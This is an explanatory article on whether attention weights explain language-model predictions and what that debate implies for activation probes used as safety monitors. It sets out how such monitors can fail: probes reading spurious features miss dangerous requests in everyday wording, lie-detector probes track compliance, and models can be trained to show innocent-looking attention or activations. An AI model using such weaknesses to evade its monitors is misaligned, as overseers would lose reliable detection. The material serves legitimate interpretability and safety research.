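# The dispute over attention as explanation, and what it implies for monitors that read a model's internal activations

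## Attention weights, activation probes and what faithfulness means

A neural network that processes language turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a series of layers and computes its output from the last layer. The numbers in between carry no labels, and the people who build or audit such networks have long wanted to interpret them. One way is to look at attention weights, which the network uses to average the representations of its input tokens. Another is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. In 2019, researchers in language processing began to dispute whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Developers of large language models now run probes to catch misuse or deception as it happens,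 and many of the objections from 2019 seem, at first sight, to apply to probes as well.

### From scores to a weighted average

Attention began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that keeps one vector for each source word and computes a new weighted average of these vectors for every word of the translation.

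Call the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$; researchers call them hidden states. A small trained component compares each $h_j$ with the current state of the translating side and returns a score $e_j$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is their total, so the weights cannot be negative and they sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

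$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j h_j$$

It then predicts the next word from $c$ and the words it has already written. Training adjusts the scoring component along with the rest of the model, and this component computes new weights for each input.

Text classifiers came to use the same mechanism. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied a version in which an encoder produces the hidden states $h_t$, a softmax produces the weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer computes the prediction from their weighted average, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t)$. The vector $\theta$ is trained, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. For a film review, a value near 0 might mean "negative" and a value near 1 "positive".

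### How heatmaps came to count as explanations

Because attention gives each position one weight, it is easy to display by shading each word according to its weight. Bahdanau and colleagues drew grids with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and took the bright cells to mark the source positions that mattered most for each translated word. The grids looked right, since the bright cells ran mostly along the diagonal and left it where French reverses the English order. For "European Economic Area", the model put the weight first on "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time.

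In translation, a reader who knows both languages can check an attention map against their own knowledge of which words correspond. There is no similar check for a sentiment classifier. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the heaviest shading falls on the word "waste", and note that it is tempting to conclude that this word produced the classification. The map is persuasive because a human reader would have picked the same word, but the network may have reached its score in some other way.

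The practice of reading attention weights as explanations spread anyway. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, suggested that their attention-based design "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes the appeal to the fact that attention weights form explicit maps from token to token that resemble the way people read, whereas the internal states of older networks were opaque. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point to one serious use, an audit of classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a biography. The auditors used the weights on words such as "she" and "he" to verify gender bias. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, still described plotting the weights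 as the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions.

### What sits at each position

An attention heatmap displays weights over words, but the formula applies them to hidden states, which can differ considerably from the words shown.

Most of the early studies used a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). This is a recurrent network, which processes the text one token at a time and computes each hidden state from the current token and the previous hidden state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. The "long short-term memory" part is a set of trained gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. "Bidirectional" means that a second network processes the text in reverse, and the two states at each position are joined into one vector. The vector at "waste" therefore contains traces of the whole text, usually strongest from nearby words. Bahdanau and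 colleagues wanted this for translation, so that each vector would summarise the surrounding words, but it makes a heatmap harder to interpret. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble with attention arose because the network computes its weights over these mixed states and people then display them over the original words. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) later compared encoders that mix the whole text, encoders that mix only close neighbours, and models with no encoder.

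Today's language models are transformers, a design without recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues introduced. Transformers use self-attention: at every layer, each position computes its own set of weights over the positions of the same text, and the weighted average goes into that position's next vector. The weights are computed from scores. The score between two positions is $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $q$ is the query vector of the position being updated, $k$ is the key vector of the other position, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in the key. Each layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel. It then adds the result to the position's existing vector, so the position keeps part of its earlier content. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

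A BiLSTM classifier with one attention layer produces one list of attention weights per text. BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, produces 144 lists per token, one for each of the 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Above the first layer, these weights apply to vectors that already mix information from different tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT's hidden states blend information from different words. They computed how sensitive each hidden state was to a small change in each input word, and expressed the result as each word's share of the total. The median share for the word at the hidden state's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share at 30% of positions. Yet a learned linear map, followed by a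 search for the nearest input word in the sentence, still recovered the right word for 93% of the vectors in the final layer. A hidden state can therefore still identify its own word even when other words account for most of what shapes it.

The same authors proved that different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same average. A head in BERT averages vectors of 64 numbers, so once a text runs to more than about 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give the same result. Texts are usually longer than that in practice, so a heatmap is often one of many that would fit the same computation.

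Abnar and Zuidema tried to correct the heatmap by tracing the weights back to the input. One of their methods, attention rollout, averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every position keeps only its own content. This accounts for what each position carries over from the layer before. The method then multiplies the tables together, from the top layer down to the words. Abnar and Zuidema call it an approximation that rests on many simplifying assumptions.

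Mixing information across tokens helps a probe more than it hinders it. Whether a request is malicious seldom depends on one word, and a classifier that reads single vectors can detect such a property only because each vector already summarises its context.

### Probes and monitors

The vector that a model computes at one layer for one token is now usually called an activation; "hidden state" is an older name for much the same thing. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of a network, in their case an image classifier, to see how well it could predict a label. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, and took care that taking a measurement would not influence the model. A probe of this kind tests whether part of the network contains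 information about a given factor. If the probe succeeds, the factor is decodable there, meaning that it is present in a form a probe can read, whether or not the network uses it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the basic linear probe for text. Take the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a text's $n$ tokens at one fixed layer, in their case from the middle of the model. With a weight vector $w$ of the same length as an activation, the probe computes

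$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The product $w^\top x_j$ gives each token a single score by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and $f$ is the average of those scores. The probe adds a constant $b$ to $f$, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and compares that value with a threshold $\tau$.

To obtain $w$ and $b$, the developers collect texts labeled, say, harmful or harmless, run them through the model, store the activations and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. They don't change the language model. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, the probe has 4,001 parameters.

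Set beside the attention classifier, the probe turns out to be a near relation:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_t \tfrac{1}{n} x_t + b\Big)$$

An attention classifier and an activation probe both take a weighted sum of hidden states and project it onto a trained vector. The basic probe gives every token the same weight. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ help produce the network's own prediction, so changing them can change that prediction, but the probe's vector $w$ is not part of the model, so deleting it doesn't change what the model does.

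An activation monitor is a probe that runs while the model works and triggers an action when its score passes the threshold $\tau$. The system might refuse the request, stop the output or send the case to a slower but better check. Raising $\tau$ lowers both the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases on which the monitor fires) and the detection rate (the share of harmful cases it catches). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes these monitors, whose targets include harmful requests and deceptive intent, as an increasingly common part of the safety systems around deployed models. Google DeepMind runs probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

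*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes this move from analysis tool to deployment tool to cost. The model already has to compute its activations to answer. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange, which Kramár and colleagues note can double the bill if the second model is about as capable as the first. They report that their chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers they compared it with. Copying the activations out of the model also adds little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that capturing one layer of a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay to a single input, which took about 26 milliseconds to process, and added 0.067% to the processing time for eight inputs at once. Those timings exclude the probe's own arithmetic, which for a linear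 probe is one multiplication per number in the activation.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible interpretations from faithful ones, and much of the argument depends on this distinction. An interpretation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. Suppose a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge will act on it with confidence.

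Researchers test for faithfulness indirectly because nobody can look up a model's "true reasoning" and compare an interpretation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that interprets two such models differently is unfaithful. The second is that when a model treats two similar inputs alike, the interpretations should also be alike. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies tests that erase the highlighted words and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that any of the three is true. They also warn that a counterexample can nearly always be found against a method, and ask researchers to assess how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input,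 instead of whether it is faithful or not.

They argue that faithfulness tests should not rely on labels supplied by people, because such labels record what the model ought to have done. This warning applies directly to probes, which developers train and score on labels of that sort. If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, its accuracy shows that the difference can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads.

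The other warning, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is against judging explanations by their usefulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. A monitor could still use the highlights to detect errors reliably for as long as the correlation held.

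### The dispute, and the question it leaves for monitors

Jain and Wallace opened the dispute in 2019 by asking whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have led to different predictions. Serrano and Smith, working independently at about the same time, tested a weaker requirement, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a trained component produces the weights, so nobody can replace them freely and still be studying the same model, and that attention may offer an explanation without being the only one. Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could train a model to hide, in its attention weights, its reliance on words an auditor would object to. A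 large literature followed. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed it in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that researchers in different areas had mostly not referred to one another's work.

Attention heatmaps and probe scores are both readings of numbers inside a model, and people readily believe the interpretations attached to them, such as that the network looked at a certain word or that the model is being deceptive. Some tests of attention explanations apply to probes almost unchanged. The attention studies altered the weights and watched the prediction, and one can similarly alter an activation along the probe's direction $w$ and watch the model's behaviour. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to show innocent-looking attention weights, and one can also train models to show innocent-looking activations. Other tests transfer less easily because they presuppose a causal claim. Someone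 who offers a heatmap as an explanation claims that the highlighted words produced the output, while someone who installs a monitor need only claim that it will raise an alarm when something is wrong, including on inputs and models it has not met before.

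## Experiments on attention weights in trained models

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with other measures of importance and whether different weights would change the prediction. The trained models classified film reviews, tweets, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge notes, answered questions about a text, and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Average text length ranged from 8 to almost 2,200 tokens.

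Most of the models used a BiLSTM, whose hidden state at each position mixes in the surrounding text. Jain and Wallace also trained versions with a much simpler encoder that transforms each word's vector separately. In those models the vector at position 12 depends only on word 12, so a heatmap over the words shows what the weights apply to.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Their first yardstick was the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes under a very small change to one word's input. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. The second was the leave-one-out effect: delete one word, run the model again and record how far the output moves. They measured that movement with the total variation distance, which for two outputs $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ over a set of classes $i$ is

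$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class, so a prediction that goes from 0.99 to 0.95 has moved by 0.04.

Each yardstick ranks the words of a text, and so do the attention weights. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The BiLSTM's average for film reviews was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about two pairs in three.

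The table gives average correlations for five kinds of text, including the lowest and highest values that Jain and Wallace report in each column.

| Text | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital notes, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
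| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Puzzles that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The gap between the encoders follows from how the gradient is calculated. When each hidden state $h_t$ depends only on its own word $x_t$, the gradient for that word is proportional to $\alpha_t \, \theta \cdot \partial h_t / \partial x_t$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is a factor in this product, so some agreement between attention and gradient is guaranteed. In a BiLSTM, every hidden state depends on every word, so the gradient is proportional to a sum over all positions, $\sum_s \alpha_s \, \theta \cdot \partial h_s / \partial x_t$, and the weight at the word's own position affects only one term.

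Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a long text lower Kendall's correlation, because their order in either ranking is more or less arbitrary. But such noise should lower every correlation, and gradients still agreed with leave-one-out effects better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. The simple encoder also reached high values on the same texts. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the rankings agree about the few most important words. They also did not treat gradients or leave-one-out effects as the truth about importance, and they said it was subjective how high a correlation must be before attention counts as an explanation. The result has stood within these limits. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized much of the rest of the paper, called this part "convincing".

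### Shuffled weights and the search for a different heatmap

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a trained model's prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights randomly among the positions, and computed the prediction again. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction. For many texts it was close to zero, even where the original weights had heavily favoured one or two words. For the negative review with its heaviest shading on "waste", the median change was 0.006.

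Shuffling finds only what chance turns up, so they also searched deliberately for the most different set of weights that would leave the output where it was. Their measure of difference was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $\alpha$ be the original weights, $\tilde{\alpha}$ the alternative, and $m$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha_t \ln \frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \tilde{\alpha}_t \ln \frac{\tilde{\alpha}_t}{m_t}$$

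The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when they never put weight on the same position. The search maximized this divergence while keeping the total variation distance between the old and new predictions to 0.01 or less. For question answering the limit was 0.05, because there are many more possible answers.

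For many texts, the search came close to the 0.69 ceiling. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second map would have attributed the prediction to "was". Jain and Wallace point out that the two words cannot both be responsible.

A case with three words shows how this can happen. Let each hidden state be a single number, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and let the weights be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

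$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.1 = 1.00$$

Now take all the weight off the first word and split it between the other two:

$$0 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 1.00$$

The word that was brightest in the heatmap is no longer highlighted, and the divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.42, but the average and the prediction are unchanged. No set of weights could move the average outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1. If the hidden states had been 3.0, 0.1 and −0.1, the same change of weights would have lowered the average from 2.4 to 0.

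Jain and Wallace also tested whether a model could tell from a discharge note if the patient had a diagnosis of diabetes. For patients who did, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal, and a search could not find very different weights that preserved it. They suspect that a few words in these notes nearly determine the answer, so a model that stops weighting them loses its evidence. Notes on patients without diabetes contain no such words, and almost any weights gave the same prediction.

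Why the first situation is so common became clearer a year later. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, start from the fact that the final layer is linear, which allows one to move it inside the sum:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The model's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores it would give if all the attention were on one position. When the BiLSTM has spread the evidence over the whole text, those single-position scores are nearly equal, so the weights have little effect on the result. In a classifier of news articles, putting all the attention on a single position gave the correct prediction an average probability of 0.89.

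The effect is weaker in some of Tutek and Šnajder's results. For film reviews, the average position gave only 0.63, and shuffling the weights lowered the model's F1, an accuracy score out of 100, by 13.4 points, compared with 3.9 points for news. On the diabetes notes, every change to the weights brought the score to zero. So although shuffling makes little difference to many individual predictions, it can still lower accuracy considerably over a whole dataset, especially when the texts are long. Adding BiLSTM layers, which mix the text further, made the weights matter less again. With three layers, shuffling lowered F1 on the film reviews by 1.4 points.

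A heatmap is harder to read when the evidence is spread over every position, but the basic probe loses little by weighting all activations equally when most of them carry the same signal.

### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply criticized the shuffling and the search. One objection, under the heading "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive", is that training fits the component that computes the weights and the other layers to one another, but Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with their own, separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could change 179 weights while holding one output steady, and its success is unsurprising. Nobody had yet shown a single model, with one set of trained parameters, that produces the alternative weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained such adversarial models and measured how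 much attention weights vary between training runs.

Jain and Wallace partly concede this, writing that the attention component itself might assign a low likelihood to their alternative weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper, turns a similar concern into a formal condition. It defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict how a stated family of interventions changes the output, and only if the model was trained on the altered states that those interventions create. Ordinary training never exposes a model to shuffled attention weights, so under this definition the shuffling experiments cannot settle whether attention is faithful.

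The objection limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the search, but some still stand. The three-word example does not depend on how the model was trained. If every hidden state points to the same class, the prediction did not depend on which of them received the weight, so in that case it is a mistake to say that the model answered "negative" because it put its weight on "waste". But the evidence does not show that "was" is an equally good explanation, since the trained model never put its weight there.

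The other objection, "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", is that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this too. They allow that attention might pick out some sufficient grounds for a prediction and leave out others, but they think a model should then highlight all of them.

Which side is right depends on what the heatmap is for. A doctor who needs a pointer to some of the evidence in a 2,000-word record can use one sufficient explanation among several. The auditors who checked an occupation classifier for its use of "she" and "he" need more than that, because the model could still have used those words through another word's hidden state even if their attention weights were low. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that asking for a single explanation is well defined under a strict notion of faithfulness, and that counterfactual tests of this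 kind have value.

Jain and Wallace's conclusions are also limited because they tried only a handful of attention designs, focused on recurrent networks, and did not test tasks such as translation, where the output is text.

### Erasing the most heavily weighted items

To test whether attention at least ranks its input vectors correctly, Serrano and Smith set an item's weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Erasing the first of the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the same change as in the worked example. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, outside the range the final layer was trained on.

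Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings in film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. The last attention layer weighted whole sentences in some models and words in others. In the sentence-weighting models with recurrent encoders, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the decision for about 9% of the Yahoo questions, 14% of the film reviews and 10% of the Amazon and Yelp reviews. Serrano and Smith found these low figures startling because the last attention layer in these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

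The weights did carry information. Erasing a random sentence changed only about 2% of the Yahoo decisions, and in the few cases where this had more effect than erasing the highest-weighted sentence, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But differences in weight were a poor guide to differences in effect. One sentence could have a weight 0.4 higher than another and hardly any more influence on the output.

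Removing the top-ranked sentence may leave a decision unchanged because other sentences also support it, as when several sentences of a question all mention sport. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A better ranking requires fewer erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of weight and gradient.

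Attention was weaker at finding a group of items that together determine a decision. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking gave a smaller decisive set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking required fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did, by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention did better at identifying a single item. In 14 of all 24 models, with and without encoders, erasing the item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than erasing the top item in the gradient ranking.

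Under every ranking, many decisions changed only after many erasures. Word-level models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until a large share of the text had been erased, including words whose weights were too small to notice on a heatmap. Decisions changed after far fewer erasures when the encoder mixed only close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was as good a guide as gradients, or better, which agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder.

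Counting changed decisions works for classifiers because they have few classes and their decisions are fairly stable. Serrano and Smith point out that a language model picks each token from a very large vocabulary, so almost any disturbance might change its top choice, and the test would need a finer measure.

### From reading attention to intervening on heads

Transformer researchers increasingly turned to interventions on whole attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes this as a move from observing correlations to testing causes, in which researchers still use attention maps to form hypotheses.

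Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. In the encoder of a translation model, this made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those the translations improved. When they removed many heads together, performance dropped sharply after about 20% of the heads in the translation model, or 40% in BERT. Like the sentences in Serrano and Smith's reviews, most heads could be removed individually but not all together.

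Attention patterns were a better guide to importance in another translation study from the same month. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) looked for heads with a recognisable role: attending to the next or previous word, linking a verb to its subject or object, or picking out the rarest words. They then put a trainable gate on each of the 48 encoder heads, penalised open gates and continued training. Closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points, and the heads with recognisable roles were the last to be closed. A separate measure of relevance mostly favoured heads that put most of their weight on a single word. The exception was the head for rare words, which spread its weights out but was the most relevant in its layer.

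Recent papers give sharper examples of the mismatch. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It reports that two heads in the first layer concentrate their attention equally, but removing one has a large effect and removing the other has almost none. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines language models that change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a cue, such as a suggested answer. Some heads, called "readers", put their largest weight on the letter the cue points to. Others, called "writers", strongly affect the answer while attending mostly elsewhere. An attention map would highlight the readers, yet in three of the models only one of the listed readers was among the eight heads that mattered most.

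In these experiments, researchers usually measure a head's effect by activation patching. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the first run's answer returns. In 2022, researchers used this method to trace how GPT-2 completes a sentence that introduces two people, repeats one name and calls for the other. Certain heads detect the repeated name, and later heads move the remaining name to the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching supports "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. Patching a head can change the answer even when deleting it does not, because other components may preserve the effect after a deletion. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), a successful patch shows what the replacement does inside the full model but does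 not prove that the chosen heads could produce the effect alone.

A coding error can also make an ablation misleading. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in an existing program for deleting heads from GPT-2. Each layer of the model joins the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them. The program zeroed a slice of the result after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head. When Huang moved the deletion to before the mixing, the new importance scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the old ones, and the two lists of the top five heads shared no heads.

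Huang then checked the corrected top five heads on fresh examples of the task, which was to copy a word from earlier in the text. Deleting one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for random heads, so the effect was real. A larger rerun gave no good evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, so some of the damage may not have been specific to copying. Huang also notes that deletion sets a head's output to exactly zero, which never happened in training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about substituted weights therefore applies to deleted heads too.

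Researchers have also studied the original question, about the weights themselves, in models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. They changed the scores before the softmax, so the weights still summed to one and later layers could respond to the change. With the largest constant, these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They got worse in a larger Llama model, though this result comes from only two runs. In OPT, losses at longer distances cancelled small gains at short ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, and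 that the amount of attention they receive is mostly a by-product.

Their evidence has gaps. They confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 tokens or more. They also found that OPT recalls facts from earlier in a text better than the smaller Llama model, and they take this as evidence against attention as an explanation. But OPT's attention falls off more slowly with distance, so someone who thinks attention explains recall would have predicted the same result.

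### Attempts to make attention faithful

If the problem comes from how ordinary training distributes information, a different kind of training might fix it. Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. They trained one version of their model with a penalty on the distance between a word's input vector and the hidden state at the same position. They trained another to predict masked words in addition to its main task, which favored retaining information about individual words.

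Both changes made predictions depend more on the weights. With the distance penalty, shuffling the weights lowered F1 on the film reviews by 43.3 points instead of 13.4, while the model's normal score fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Tutek and Šnajder stress that this is "by no means" sufficient. Sensitivity to shuffling shows that fewer alternative heatmaps would give the same answer, but a heatmap can pass that test and still divide credit wrongly among the words. Their definition of a faithful heatmap is also doubtful, since it requires weight on the words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

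Jain and Wallace had suggested sparse attention, which ignores most positions completely, as a way forward. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in a standard transformer a little information flows along every permitted connection. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The same query and key vectors that produce the weight also determine the probability that its gate is 1 (open). They continue training a finished language model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error close to the original level.

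GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Draye and colleagues then used patching to find the parts of each model that account for 90% of its preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components than the originals.

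A closed gate shows that nothing passed directly from one position to the other in that head on that input, which is a firmer conclusion than a small attention weight supports. When a gate is open, the reader still has to find out what passed through it, because the vectors above the first layer mix information from different positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the drawback of the approach. The tidier attention maps belong to the fine-tuned model, so anyone who wants to audit the original has to show separately that the two work in the same way.

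## Experiments on what activation probes read

Researchers test a probe by altering the activation along the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test has no exact counterpart here, because shuffling the probe's weights would only break the probe.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an influential version of this experiment in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). Jacovi and Goldberg were among the four authors. The group trained a linear probe for a property such as a word's part of speech, then subtracted from every activation $x$ its component along the probe's weight vector $w$:

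$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\, w$$

After this step $w^\top \tilde{x}$ is zero for every text, so that probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the group repeated both steps until a new probe did little better than guessing. They then measured how well the model still predicted words. How easily a probe could decode a property did not reliably indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

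*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) repeats two requirements that later researchers set for experiments that remove a property from a model's activations. The removal must be complete, leaving no trace of the property for the model to use, and selective, removing nothing else.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose an activation holds just two numbers, $d$ and $c$. The number $d$ is positive when a request is dangerous, and $c$ is positive when the text names chemicals. The model refuses whenever $d$ is positive and does not use $c$. A developer trains a probe to detect dangerous requests, using texts in which every dangerous request names chemicals and no harmless one does. Either number would separate the labels, and if $c$ tracks the labels with a little less noise, the probe puts its weight on $c$.

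| Request | $d$ | $c$ | Model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, names chemicals (in training) | +1 | +1 | refuses | fires |
| Harmless, no chemicals (in training) | −1 | −1 | answers | silent |
| Chemistry homework | −1 | +1 | answers | fires |
| Dangerous, in everyday words | +1 | −1 | refuses | silent |

The probe makes no mistakes on the first two rows, and it would make none on a thousand new texts of the same two kinds. The developer can find the problem without new texts by running an ablation. Setting $c$ to zero everywhere makes the probe give every request the same score, but doesn't change which requests the model refuses. If the developer sets $d$ to zero instead, the model answers every request, and the probe still flags the same ones as before.

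In the last two rows, the features differ. The monitor raises a false alarm on chemistry homework and misses a dangerous request in everyday words, although the activation contained the information needed to catch it. Nobody could have predicted from the ablation that such requests would arrive. If they never do, a probe that reads $c$ works as well as one that reads $d$. Whether a detector has to read a cause at all is a separate question.

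*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. A truth probe built on earlier published designs scored 0.90 on models playing personas whose views contradict the facts. It scored 0.16, far below chance, on a test designed to expose probes that track compliance instead of truth, so the signal it had learned was mostly inverted there. A related probe trained to detect lies scored 0.90 and 0.11 on the same two tests. Adding "forced-opposite" questions to the training data broke the link between truth and compliance. A probe trained with them scored 0.98 on the personas and 1.00 on the compliance test.

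### Which parts of a probe's direction affect the answer

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and one direction through them can combine signals that the model uses with signals that it ignores. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed one such direction. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements about cities, inventors, translations and similar subjects, and instructed it to answer incorrectly with one word, True or False. Their probe, a truth direction from earlier work, read the activation at the last prompt token in layer 20. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random true statement scored above a random false one 98% of the time.

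To split the direction they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

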